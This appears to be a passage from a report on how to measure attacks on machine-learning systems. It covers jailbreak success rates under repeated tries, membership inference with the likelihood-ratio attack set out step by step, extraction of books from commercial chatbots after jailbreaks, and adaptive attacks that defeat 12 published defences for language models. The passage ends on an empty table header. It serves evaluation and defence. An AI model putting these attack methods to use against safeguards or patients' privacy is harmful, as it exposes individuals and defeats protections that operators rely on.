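The third option addresses the cause of the problem, but producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. The hospital must also know exactly which program it wants the contractor to run. If it hired the contractor for their expertise in designing the model, it may not know enough to specify one.

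## How the success of an attack is measured

Nobody can prove that the hospital's assistant gives only harmless answers, so the hospital hires a security firm to attack both the assistant and the diagnostic model. The firm reports a success rate of 2 percent, but the hospital can't act on that number until it knows what the firm counted. It could mean that 2 percent of the firm's prompts worked, that the assistant eventually answered 2 percent of the requests it should refuse, or that an attacker could identify 2 percent of the patients.

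### Success rates and repeated tries

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of targets, on which an attack reaches its goal. For a chat assistant, a target is usually a request it should refuse, and an attempt is one prompt that tries to get it answered. Suppose a tester makes ten attempts at each of 100 requests, and exactly one attempt succeeds for 30 of those requests. The success rate is 3 percent per attempt and 30 percent per target.

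Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published success rates mostly count the targets on which at least one try worked, so researchers can raise the rates by allowing more tries. If an attack works 1 percent of the time, the probability that at least one of 100 independent tries succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 percent. With 392 tries, it is 98 percent. An earlier study reported a success rate of 89 percent for its own attack and 31 percent for a rival. The study's attack used the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while the rival had only one response, so the two rates can't show which attack is better.

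Repeating a request can work almost as well as a sophisticated jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues collected 50 responses to each of 160 unaltered requests from a version of Meta's Llama 2 model that was set to respond very randomly. At least one response counted as a success for 83 percent of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88 percent on the same model with about 50 tries, though with a different judge of success. A new jailbreak should therefore have to beat plain repetition with the same number of tries.

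An attack's average success rate per try does not determine its success rate after many tries. If every request has a 1 percent chance of succeeding on each try, about 63 percent of requests will succeed at least once in 100 tries. The average is also 1 percent if one request in a hundred always works and the others never do, but then more tries achieve nothing. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries. One attack on GPT-4.1-mini did worse than another with a single try but better with 15.

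They model the differences between requests with a standard family of curves, the beta distributions, and derive a formula for predicting the success rate after N tries from a test with n tries:

rate after N tries ≈ 1 − (1 − rate after n tries) × (n/N)^α

The tester estimates α from how unevenly the successes are spread over the requests. If 100 tries per request break 60 percent of requests and α is 0.4, then 1,000 tries should break about 84 percent. If all requests were equally vulnerable, the figure would be more than 99.9 percent. In the experiments, predictions for 1,000 tries based on 100 tries were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

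*The Great Pretender* (2026) uses the opposite rule and counts a request as broken only if every attempt succeeds. An attack that works 90 percent of the time has only a 35 percent chance of working ten times in a row. The strict count helps in judging how far an attacker could rely on the attack, for example when they have only one chance to plant an instruction in a referral letter.

A test with no successes still leaves some risk. If an attack had a true success rate of 1 percent, 300 independent attempts would all fail about 5 percent of the time. After 300 failures, the tester can therefore say with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below about 1 percent. At a rate just under that, an attacker who can keep trying still has a good chance of eventually succeeding. The limit applies only to the attack and kind of request tested, and a better attack may succeed on the first try.

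### Who decides what counts as a success

The judge of success is often another language model, and it makes mistakes. If p is the true success rate, the tester should expect to measure

(share of successes the judge accepts) × p + (share of failures it accepts) × (1 − p)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, an attack works half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80 percent of the responses from each. On the first system, the judge labels 90 percent of successful attacks and 30 percent of failed ones as successful. On the second, it labels 76 and 16 percent as successful. The measured success rates are therefore 60 and 46 percent, and the first system looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes about it.

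Repeated attempts increase the chance that a judge will wrongly record a success. If a judge counts 1 percent of failed attempts as successes, and its errors are independent, it will mark 98 percent of requests as broken after 392 responses to each request, even if the assistant refused every time.

Some of the requests used to test attacks may not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set that included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. The set also had ten requests about political activities, and they found only one where complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy.

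### Query effort

Query effort is the number of requests an attacker must send to the model before the attack works. Testers often average it over successful cases only, which makes attacks that succeed only on easy targets look more efficient than they are.

Suppose two attacks each try to fool the hospital's model on 100 scans, with a limit of 10,000 queries per scan. The first fools ten scans with 50 queries each and fails on the rest. The second fools the same ten with 50 queries each, and another 80 with 1,000 each. Averaged over successes only, the first attack uses 50 queries and the second uses 894, so the second looks about 18 times less efficient, although it does at least as well on every scan.

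A curve showing the share of scans fooled after 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries avoids this problem. The HEART library's *Evaluation Metrics*, the documentation for a set of testing tools, also recommends reporting a model's performance as a function of the attacker's effort. The curve should include failed attacks, because difficulty varies a lot between images. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared many attacks on image classifiers and found that images far from the model's decision boundary, where its answer changes, took more queries.

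Queries also differ in how much they reveal. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's answers, describes an attacker who copies a classifier of handwritten digits. If each reply gives only the predicted digit, the attacker needs 1,000 queries to make a copy that is 95 percent accurate. If each reply also shows how the answer depends on every pixel, ten queries are enough. A limit of 100 queries a day would stretch the first attack over ten days but would not slow the second.

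### Precision and the base rate

Attack precision is the share of an attacker's positive claims that are true. For membership inference, it depends on the attack's true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR) and on the base rate π, the share of members among the people the attacker checks:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Suppose an attack catches 10 percent of members at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, and the attacker checks 10,000 people:

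| Members among the 10,000 | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (50%) | 500 | 5 | 99% |
| 100 (1%) | 10 | 9.9 | 50% |

Researchers traditionally test membership inference attacks on equal numbers of members and non-members. Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020) consider this unrealistic in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*. They give the example of a model trained on a hospital's patients during an epidemic, where the non-members could be everyone else in the city. In *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2020) criticised earlier studies for not reporting the attacks' high false positive rates.

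*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) recalculated published results for a base rate of 10 percent. Only 16 of 61 combinations of attack and dataset kept a precision of at least 95 percent. Precision alone can also mislead, since one attack had reached 100 percent precision but identified only a single member.

The attacker must also choose how confident the model has to be about a record before the attack flags it. Researchers often set this threshold using the target model's true membership list, which a real attacker would not have. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, instead set it using 255 reference models with known members. They aimed for a false positive rate of 0.001 percent on models trained to avoid overfitting, but the actual rate averaged 0.033 percent.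 Precision fell from 100 percent to 91 percent at a base rate of 10 percent, and to 67 percent at a base rate of 1 percent. The 67 percent figure had a standard deviation of 35 points across target models.

An attack with 50 percent precision is still harmful if the base rate is 1 percent, because a flagged person is 50 times as likely as a random candidate to be a cancer patient. Jebreel and Sánchez accept that a list of flagged people could give an attacker people to investigate further, though it is weak evidence about any one of them. An attacker can also raise the base rate by first narrowing the candidates to people who live near the clinic. Testers should therefore publish the true and false positive rates, so that the hospital can calculate precision for any attacker it is concerned about.

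### Why averages hide confident attacks

Researchers used to summarise membership attacks by their average accuracy or by their AUC (the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate). The AUC is the probability that an attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect attack gets 1.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) compares two imaginary attacks. One is always right about a known 0.1 percent of people and guesses about everyone else. The other has a 50.05 percent chance of being right about any given person. Their average accuracy is the same, but among the hospital's 20,000 patients, the first would expose about 20 with certainty, while the second would be practically useless.

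They found a similar problem in a real attack, which flags records as members when the model's error on them is low. The attack was right 60 percent of the time on average, but only 48 percent of the time on the 1 percent of images it was most confident were members. It was better at recognising non-members, and was always right about the 1 percent of images with the highest error. That would be of little use to an insurer looking for cancer patients, because the insurer needs to identify members.

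The AUC has the same weakness, because more than half of it comes from false positive rates above 50 percent, where an attack wrongly flags most non-members as members. *ImpMIA* (2025) reports two attacks with the same AUC of about 0.81, one of which found far more members than the other at very low false positive rates.

Carlini and colleagues proposed reporting the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, such as 0.1 percent, as is common in other areas of computer security. This became the standard for membership inference because it measures how many members of the training data an attacker can identify with few false alarms. Unlike precision, it doesn't depend on the base rate. But it is an average over members, so it can fail to show that some people are much more exposed than others.

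Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes many non-members. With 1,000 non-members, a single false alarm gives a rate of 0.1 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent, a tester must find no false alarms among about 3,000 non-members, using a threshold fixed on other data.

The list of people flagged at such low rates is also unstable. Jebreel and Sánchez found that it changed a lot when they repeated the training, while a ranking of records by vulnerability was steadier. If the hospital removed the patients flagged in one test, it might not protect the most vulnerable ones.

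### The smallest change that works

For manipulated scans, a tester can allow changes up to a fixed size and count how many attacks succeed, or look for the smallest change that makes the model give a wrong answer, called the minimal perturbation. Both results depend on how the tester measures size. For example, one change to a standard colour photograph could raise every value by one brightness level, while another could raise a single value from 0 to the maximum of 255. The first change is larger when measured by Euclidean length, but 255 times smaller when measured by the largest change to any value.

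An attack can give only an upper limit on the minimal perturbation. If it finds a harmful change of length 2, the smallest one is at most 2, but a better attack might find one of length 1.5. A certificate gives a lower limit. If the hospital has a certificate of 1.16 for the same scan and classifier, the smallest harmful change is between 1.16 and 2.

The share of scans that survive one attack is likewise only an upper limit on the share that would survive every attack. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested how much such results depend on the attacker's methods. One attack succeeded 87 percent of the time against an undefended model but only 2 percent of the time against a model with a defence from 2020. Another attack's success rate against the most robust models rose from 1.3 to 12.6 percent when the researchers prepared its images on a similarly defended model, so the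 lower rate was partly due to poor preparation.

Testers also divide by different totals. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 scans right, and an attack makes it get 20 of those 80 wrong. The HEART library would report a robust accuracy of 60 percent, counting all 100 scans, and an adversarial accuracy of 75 percent, counting only the 80.

For text, the distance between the original and the altered version is a poor measure of harm. Deleting "no" from "no sign of relapse" reverses the meaning, whereas rewording the whole sentence could leave the meaning intact. A jailbreak usually doesn't need to resemble any original text, so testers of chat assistants generally measure whether an attack succeeds and how many tries it takes. If an attacker puts an instruction in a referral letter, it would be more useful to measure how often staff notice it.

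### Time, money and expertise

The number of queries doesn't include the work an attacker does on their own computers. In *SoK*, a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) criticise the habit of comparing attacks after the same number of computing steps. A real attacker would care more about how long an attack takes. When they gave attacks equal time, the faster ones could run for more steps, and some succeeded notably more often.

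A tester should also separate the work of preparing an attack from the work needed for each target. Training 256 reference models is a lot of work to find out about one politician, but little work per person if an insurer can reuse them for 5,000 applicants. Whether they can be reused depends on the attack. One version of the attack by Carlini and colleagues needs some models trained with each target's record and others trained without it, while a version that takes less computation needs only models trained without it.

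Expertise can't be measured in a unit like this, but the firm can at least report how many people worked on the attack, how long they took, and whether they had studied the hospital's defences.

### Similarity scores for synthetic data

The hospital might publish synthetic patient records instead of its model. A generative model can produce such records with statistics similar to those of the real ones. Vendors often support their privacy claims with the distance to closest record, which measures how far each synthetic record is from the nearest real one. The data passes if these distances are large enough. According to *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), half of the leading vendors rely only on such similarity scores.

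These scores involve no attacker whose guesses can be right or wrong, so they don't measure the success of an attack. If one of 20,000 synthetic records is an exact copy of Anna's, the average distance barely changes. Conversely, a synthetic record may closely match a healthy 40-year-old man's because many such men have similar values, in which case the match reveals nothing about him.

In *The search for better empirical privacy metrics*, Haney, Pujol and Ted report successful attacks on every combination of dataset and algorithm they tried. Open-source tools with default settings had rated the data safe in many of these cases. In *A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data*, an expert panel discouraged using similarity scores to measure privacy and recommended measuring how well an attacker could infer membership or attributes.

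The scores can even help an attacker. *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics* (2023) describes an attack on a service that reports how many synthetic records exactly match real ones. The attacker generates a dataset and requests its score, then adds Anna's record and requests the score again. If the score changes, Anna was in the training data.

*Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) found that similarity scores correlated strongly with the results of attacks and took much less computing time, so they may be useful as a quick check for widespread copying. But even with a strong correlation across datasets, an individual dataset could pass and still expose a few patients. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026) also notes that attacks can succeed often even when the scores are good.

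### What a complete report should state

Oksuz and colleagues and Chouldechova and colleagues both recommend reporting standards for attack tests. Combined with the problems above, their advice suggests that the security firm should tell the hospital:

- what the attacker wanted, knew and could access, including exactly what the model returned for each query
- what counted as a success, who judged it, and how often the judge was wrong for each system and attack
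- how many targets the firm tested, how it chose them, and whether it left any out
- how success grew with the number of tries or queries, with failures included
- for membership attacks, the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, the number of non-members, how the firm set the threshold, and the precision at realistic base rates
- for manipulated scans, how the firm measured the size of a change and the largest change it allowed
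- how much the results varied between targets and between repeated training runs
- how well a simple baseline did, such as repeating the request or guessing from general knowledge
- the time, money, hardware and expertise the attack took, and whether the attackers adapted it to the defence
- which attacks and ways of reaching the model the firm did not test

The firm should also keep the result of each attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their comparisons because the saved data from earlier studies was not detailed enough to recalculate the rates.

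## Attacks that recover training data

An attacker who wants to know whether the hospital trained its model on Anna's record can start with the model's confidence. High confidence alone is weak evidence, because a model can be very confident about an easy scan that was not in its training data. The likelihood-ratio attack, which Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2021, corrects for this by estimating how confident the model would be about Anna's record with and without that record in its training data. Researchers still use it as the standard for judging other membership attacks.

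### The likelihood-ratio attack

The attack has five steps:

1. The attacker obtains Anna's record, including the correct answer, and a collection of similar records from other people.
2. They train many comparison models on random samples of this collection and add Anna's record to half of the samples.
3. They run Anna's record through every comparison model and note the confidence p that each gives to the correct answer. They convert p to log(p/(1 − p)), because the converted values roughly follow a bell curve.
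4. They fit one bell curve to the models trained with Anna's record and another to the models trained without it.
5. They query the hospital's model once and calculate how much likelier its answer is under the first curve than under the second. If this ratio exceeds a threshold, they conclude that Anna's record was in the training data.

Suppose the models trained with Anna's record average 3 on the converted scale and the others average 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The hospital's model gives the correct answer a confidence of 95 percent, which converts to 2.94. That value is about 6.6 times as likely under the curve for models trained with her record as under the curve for the others. If the attacker had thought there was a 1 percent chance that Anna was a patient, they should now think it is about 6 percent.

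Earlier membership inference attacks applied one confidence threshold to every record. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) notes that adjusting the threshold for each record makes these attacks much more accurate.

The attacker needs similar data, a rough knowledge of the model's design, access to its confidence values, and enough computing power to train a few hundred models. Training that many models is affordable for small medical classifiers. Knolle and colleagues estimate that repeating all their experiments would take about 900 hours on one data-centre graphics processor. For a large language model, training even one comparison model costs too much for most attackers. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) calls retraining the main obstacle to using such attacks in routine audits, although newer variants need far fewer comparison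 models.

The attacker also needs Anna's record. TUM's *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), a press release about the study by Knolle and colleagues, suggests that an attacker might get it through a cyberattack. But if the attacker stole her scan from the cancer clinic, they would already know she was a patient there. The attack reveals more when the record looks harmless, like a routine blood test.

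### The risk to individual patients

Knolle and colleagues measured how exposed each patient was in seven clinical datasets:

| Dataset | Type of record | Records | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | chest X-rays | 224,313 | 64,539 |
| MIMIC-CXR | chest X-rays | 377,110 | 65,379 |
| EMBED | mammograms | 360,159 | 19,429 |
| FairVision | images of the retina | 28,542 | 28,542 |
| Fitzpatrick 17k | skin images | 16,523 | unknown |
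| PTB-XL | electrocardiograms | 21,799 | 18,869 |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | emergency department records | 418,007 | 201,213 |

For each dataset they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients, so every record was in the training data of 100 models and missing from the other 100. They then compared the two groups' confidence about that record. If the converted confidence values have means m₁ (with the record) and m₀ (without it) and standard deviations s₁ and s₀, then

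AUC for the record = Φ((m₁ − m₀)/√(s₁² + s₀²))

With Anna's numbers from the example above, the AUC is Φ(2/√2), or 0.92. If the hospital trained one model with her record and one without it, the first would be more confident about her 92 percent of the time. If the means differed by only 0.1, the AUC would be 0.53, which is barely better than guessing. A patient's score is the highest score among their records, since identifying one record is enough to reveal that the patient was in the training data.

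The models were small, with about 1.5 million parameters, and the researchers took steps to prevent overfitting, a problem that makes membership attacks easier. Average attack success was close to guessing on all seven datasets, but each had a small group of highly vulnerable patients, and for some patients the attack was almost always right. Averages measured at very low false positive rates did not reveal these patients either. In Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*, Knolle comments that "privacy that only works on average has little meaning."

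Some patients remained exposed even when the attacker had only part of their record. Age, sex, main complaints and vital signs were enough for the emergency department data, as was one of the twelve leads for the electrocardiograms.

These scores are close to a worst case, because the researchers trained all 200 models on the hospitals' own data, while a real attacker would have to estimate the two curves from other people's records. The scores are still unlikely to be due to chance. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, applied the same method to chest X-rays and also ran it with randomly reassigned membership. In that control, 99 percent of patients scored below about 0.61, even though taking each patient's highest score raises the scores overall.

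Larger models exposed more patients. On the skin images, the share of patients with a score of at least 0.95 was zero for the smallest network, then rose to 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 as the networks and images got larger. Diagnostic performance also improved, so a developer would have a reason to choose the riskiest model. On CheXpert the risk also grew with size, but the largest type of network was no better at diagnosis. Knolle and colleagues trained all these models with settings tuned for the small network, so better settings might have reduced the leakage from the large ones.

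One proposed explanation for this pattern is that a model can do well on rare cases only if it memorises unusual training records. If so, some conflict between accuracy and privacy is unavoidable, particularly for rare diseases.

The most exposed patients often belonged to groups with few records in the data. Among the most vulnerable 1 percent of emergency department records, patients with Medicaid, US public insurance for people on low incomes, were 2.3 times as common as in the whole dataset. Black patients were 31 percent more common and cancer patients 18 percent more common. Among the mammograms, findings suspicious of cancer were almost 13 times as common in the most vulnerable 1 percent, although the models learned only to classify breast density and never received these findings. Group size explains part of this, but its correlation with vulnerability was only weak to moderate.

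Askari and Golnari tried to protect these groups by removing signs of race, sex and age from what the model learns, but this made no difference to leakage. How easily a patient's demographics could be read from the model's internal representation barely predicted how exposed the patient was. The design of the model mattered much more. They took an existing image model, froze it, and trained only a small final component on CheXpert. With a simple linear component, 1.4 percent of patients had a score of at least 0.9. With a small neural network trained for 30 passes over the data, 59.6 percent did, and diagnosis was no better. The image model's original training data included CheXpert, which may have inflated both figures. Even so, the hospital should try the simplest final component first.

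### Why early tests on language models were invalid

The hospital might also train its chat assistant on patients' letters. Faulty tests produced many of the results published up to about 2024 that suggested membership attacks worked well on language models, with AUCs of around 0.8.

To test an attack, researchers need some texts that were in the training data and some that were not. Developers of language models rarely publish their training data, so researchers sorted texts by date instead. One popular benchmark, WikiMIA, counted Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as in the training data and articles from after the start of 2023 as outside it. An attack can do well on this benchmark by recognising newer topics and vocabulary, even if it reveals nothing about the model's training.

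*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) demonstrated the flaw with classifiers that never used the language model. One, which looked only at which words an article contained, identified 94.7 percent of the members at a false positive rate of 5 percent, far better than the best attack published for that benchmark, according to *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) found the same flaw by running a leading attack on two sets of Wikipedia articles, neither of which the model had trained on. The attack still separated the older set from the newer one.

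Removing duplicates can also spoil a test. If researchers discard non-members that resemble the training data, the remaining non-members are unusual texts, and a classifier can learn to identify them by vocabulary alone.

A journalist who wants to prove in court that a company trained its model on her article has to show that her test would rarely give a positive result if the company hadn't used it. To do that, she needs comparable articles that the company certainly did not use. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that without such a sample nobody can tell how well any attack works, including attacks that don't exist yet. Collecting the articles afterwards will probably bring back the problem with dates.

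Wang and colleagues built a fair test for models whose developers publish the training data and its order. Because developers shuffle the data before training, texts just before and just after any point differ only by chance. The researchers took a partly trained model, used the earlier texts as members and the later ones as non-members, and checked that word-based classifiers could not tell the two groups apart. They then tried six published attacks on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and none had an AUC significantly above 0.5.

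### What stronger attacks achieve

None of these six attacks used comparison models, so their failure could mean either that language models leak little or that the attacks were weak. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 comparison models with up to a billion parameters each in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. With 128 comparison models per attack, the likelihood-ratio attack clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 on models trained in the usual way, with one pass over the data. Training a model for ten passes raised the AUC from 0.57 to 0.80. Larger models were not consistently more vulnerable when the training data grew with the model, unlike in the medical study, where the data stayed the same.

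An autumn 2026 experiment provides the clearest evidence so far of how a single training document affects a model. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) used OLMo 2 1B, a language model whose training data and recipe are published by its developer, the Allen Institute for AI. They made 7,814 pairs of similar documents, randomly chose one from each pair, and repeated the last stage of the model's pretraining with the chosen documents inserted. The institute's original model was trained on the same data in the same order, but without the insertions, so it was an almost perfect comparison.

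For new documents the model saw once, comparing the two models gave an AUC of 0.767, but the attack identified only 3.8 percent of members at a false positive rate of 1 percent. A refined score raised this to 8.8 percent, and setting a separate threshold for each source of documents raised it to 31.4 percent. Outsiders would not have such a perfect comparison model, but one trained on the same data in a different order was nearly as useful. Attacks with no comparison model performed close to chance.

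The attack worked much better on documents the model had seen repeatedly. For scientific papers, it caught most members at a 1 percent false positive rate once the model had seen them somewhere between four and eight times. Averaging scores across documents also helped. When Banaei and colleagues did this for 20 documents, each seen once, the AUC reached 0.99. This is worrying for the hospital, because a patient with a long illness may have 20 letters on file. An attacker would need those letters and similar ones that the hospital had not used, so the result may not carry over fully. Later training the model to follow instructions reduced the average effect by only about a tenth.

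### Text recovered from deployed models

Detecting that a text was in the training data is much easier than getting the model to reproduce it. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that their attack ranked as most likely to be in the training data, of which 713 were, and estimated how hard each would be to extract. Even for the easiest of those 713, an attacker who already had the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90 percent chance of getting the next 50.

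The model in that experiment was small and had seen each text once. Large commercial models have seen famous books many times. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover books from four commercial systems in August and September 2025. They gave each system the opening words and repeatedly requested a continuation. Two of the systems first needed a jailbreak. The best runs for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* recovered these shares of the book, counting only long passages that were nearly word for word:

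| System | Share of the book recovered | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | no |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | no |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | yes |

The researchers used different settings for each system and warn against treating the table as a ranking. They mostly chose books that an openly available model had memorised, and most of their runs on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10 percent or less. Newer models have since replaced all four systems. Still, the experiment shows that a deployed system with safeguards can contain a nearly complete copy of a long text and output it to a customer.

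A patient's letter is much less likely to be memorised than a bestseller, because it usually appears only once. The hospital should worry more about text that its records repeat, such as a case history that doctors copy from one letter to the next. It can reduce this risk by removing duplicates before training.

### Are the attacks weaker in real life?

Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, thinks the literature overstates how effective most of these attacks are. He worries that Europe will hold back its AI industry with rules against exaggerated risks, and concludes that defences as burdensome as differential privacy may often be unnecessary. The paper is conceptual and has no experiments of its own.

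He begins with an attacker, Alice, who knows a few facts about her neighbour Neil and finds a matching record in a model's training data. Unless the data covers the whole population, the record could belong to someone else with the same age, job and postcode, so Neil can plausibly deny that it is his. If the data does cover everyone, Alice knew before she attacked that Neil was in it.

This is a good argument about attackers who know only a few common facts, but it doesn't work for scans, because nobody else has Anna's chest X-ray. The second half also depends on what "everyone" means. If the hospital trains on all patients of its cancer clinic, the data is complete for the clinic. But Alice doesn't know whether Neil was ever a patient there, and she could find out through a successful attack.

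Domingo-Ferrer adds that Alice learns nothing sensitive if the matching records differ in the attribute she is interested in, such as income. He accepts that membership reveals a disease if everyone in the data has it, as in the hospital's case. His view has more support for models trained on the general population. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) also argues that detecting membership is not enough to show a privacy risk, and recommends that testers check whether the information an attacker must supply identifies one person.

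Throughout, he requires Alice's inference to be unequivocal. That is a high standard, because an insurer can profit from raising a premium based on a probability.

He also objects that attacks succeed mostly on overfitted models. He cites a review he co-wrote, which found no attack that was both reliable and computationally practical against an accurate model that wasn't overfitted. Another paper, which he co-wrote with Jebreel and Sánchez, provides good evidence for part of this. On a standard set of small photographs, the likelihood-ratio attack caught 10.3 percent of members at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. Standard techniques against overfitting cut this to 2.7 percent, and starting from a pretrained model cut it to 0.5 percent. Accuracy rose from 93.6 to 97.0 percent.

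The hospital should use these techniques, but they may not protect everyone. The figures are averages, and Knolle and colleagues found patients with near-perfect attack scores in models they had trained with similar precautions. Pretraining isn't a reliable defence either. The network that exposed one in ten people in the skin images had been pretrained on more than 14 million photographs, and Askari and Golnari also used a pretrained model. The objection about cost is stronger, because Knolle and colleagues' cheap attack on public models had an AUC of only 0.61 to 0.65, and their near-perfect scores relied on data that few attackers would have.

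Domingo-Ferrer also dismisses property inference, in which an attacker learns something general about the training data, such as whether it consists mainly of images of white men. He is right that this seldom reveals anything about one person. He makes an exception for training on people's phones, where all the data on one device may belong to its owner.

He argues that to reconstruct a record, an attacker would have to guess it and then run a membership attack to check the guess. A record containing 64 bits of information would be as hard to find this way as a 64-bit cryptographic key. He regards prompting a language model for its training data as another form of guessing. The book experiment is hard to reconcile with this view, because the model supplied the text of a whole novel, which nobody could guess from its opening words.

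Ahmed and colleagues could compare the output with the published book, but someone who gets a chat assistant to produce a plausible medical letter can't easily tell whether it is real. This makes the attack less useful to a blackmailer, though it wouldn't reassure a patient whose letter appeared with her name on it.

His scepticism therefore fits large language models and text they have seen only once, where even very expensive attacks do poorly. It fits small medical models much less well, especially when everyone in the data has the same disease. Most of his evidence is averages, and he published before the patient-level results appeared.

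### Attack resistance in European law

Domingo-Ferrer says that EU rules implicitly treat releasing a model as comparable to releasing its training data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, is more flexible. Its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024 says that regulators should decide case by case whether a model is anonymous, and should not assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous information, so a hospital has much more freedom with a model that counts as anonymous.

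A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about the people in its training data is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, which amounts to choosing a threat model.

The Board expects regulators to look at how many attack tests a developer ran, how good they were, and whether they covered current attacks, including membership inference, reconstruction and the repetition of training data. It also lists as evidence how the developer selected and cleaned the data, whether the training method protects privacy, and how well all this is documented. Even if the model leaks nothing, a developer may fail the assessment because of poor documentation.

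The opinion sets no numerical limit, so a regulator must decide whether a given AUC or true positive rate is low enough to count as "insignificant". That decision could depend on whether the regulator considers average or individual risk. The small models that Knolle and colleagues tested would look safe on average, yet some exposed a few patients almost completely. Because the GDPR protects individuals, the hospital would be unwise to rely on the average.

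France's regulator, the CNIL, followed with practical guidance in July 2025. It expects developers who trained a model on personal data to analyse whether the model is anonymous and document the result. This analysis will often involve attacking their own model.

The GDPR also tells regulators to consider technological developments when they judge whether someone could be identified. If the hospital keeps the model on its own server, it can repeat the tests when a better attack appears and withdraw the model if the model fails. If it has put the weights online, it can still repeat the tests, but it can't take back copies that others have downloaded.

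## Attacks on defences against manipulated inputs, and the skill they take

Researchers also keep finding better attacks on defences against manipulated inputs, often soon after a defence is published. In many cases, they read how the defence works and adapt a known attack to get round it, something the developers had not tried hard enough to do themselves.

Defences for image classifiers have the longest record of being broken. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences later found to be ineffective. By their count, Athalye and colleagues broke eight in 2018 and Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen in 2020. Researchers attack defences in batches because breaking a single one no longer counts as a research contribution.

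The most common cause of these false claims is gradient masking. The usual attack on an image classifier uses the same mathematics as training. It computes how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error (the gradient), shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error, and repeats. Suppose the hospital rounds every pixel to one of 16 brightness levels before its model reads a scan. A tiny change to a pixel now usually disappears in the rounding, so its computed effect is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. The hospital would see the attack fail and might conclude that its model is robust, even though slightly larger changes can still push pixels to the next level, and some combinations of them may turn "relapse" into "clear". An attacker who knows about the rounding can calculate the direction as if there were no rounding, then test the altered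 scan on the complete system.

### Twelve defences for language models

Developers of defences for language models have repeated this mistake, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). Many test a defence on a fixed list of attack texts that worked on earlier models. Others run a general-purpose attack program with a small budget and don't adjust it to the defence. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tailored their attacks to each of 12 published defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences.

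All the attacks repeat the same loop. The attacker proposes a text, scores how close it came to the goal, keeps the most promising attempts and uses them to write the next ones. The researchers used four families of attack, which differ in how they produce the proposals:

- **Gradient methods** calculate which replacement words would make the desired output more likely. They require the model's weights. Because text changes in jumps, unlike brightness, the researchers consider these methods unreliable and used them against only one defence.
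- **Reinforcement learning** trains a language model to be the attacker. In each session it has five rounds to improve its text, using the target's replies and a score. The program then adjusts the attacker's weights to favour whatever scored well. The attacker also receives the part of the defence's paper that explains the method.
- **Search** keeps a pool of candidate texts. One language model rewrites the promising ones and another rates the results from 1 to 10, for up to 800 queries per scenario.
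- **Human attackers** took part in an online contest with 40 challenges, more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The 12 defences fall into four groups. Some add instructions about which text to trust. Some train the model on examples of attacks. Some use a second model to block suspicious text. The rest rely on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. The table gives the best result of an automated attack on each.

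| Approach | Defence | Success of the attack |
|---|---|---|
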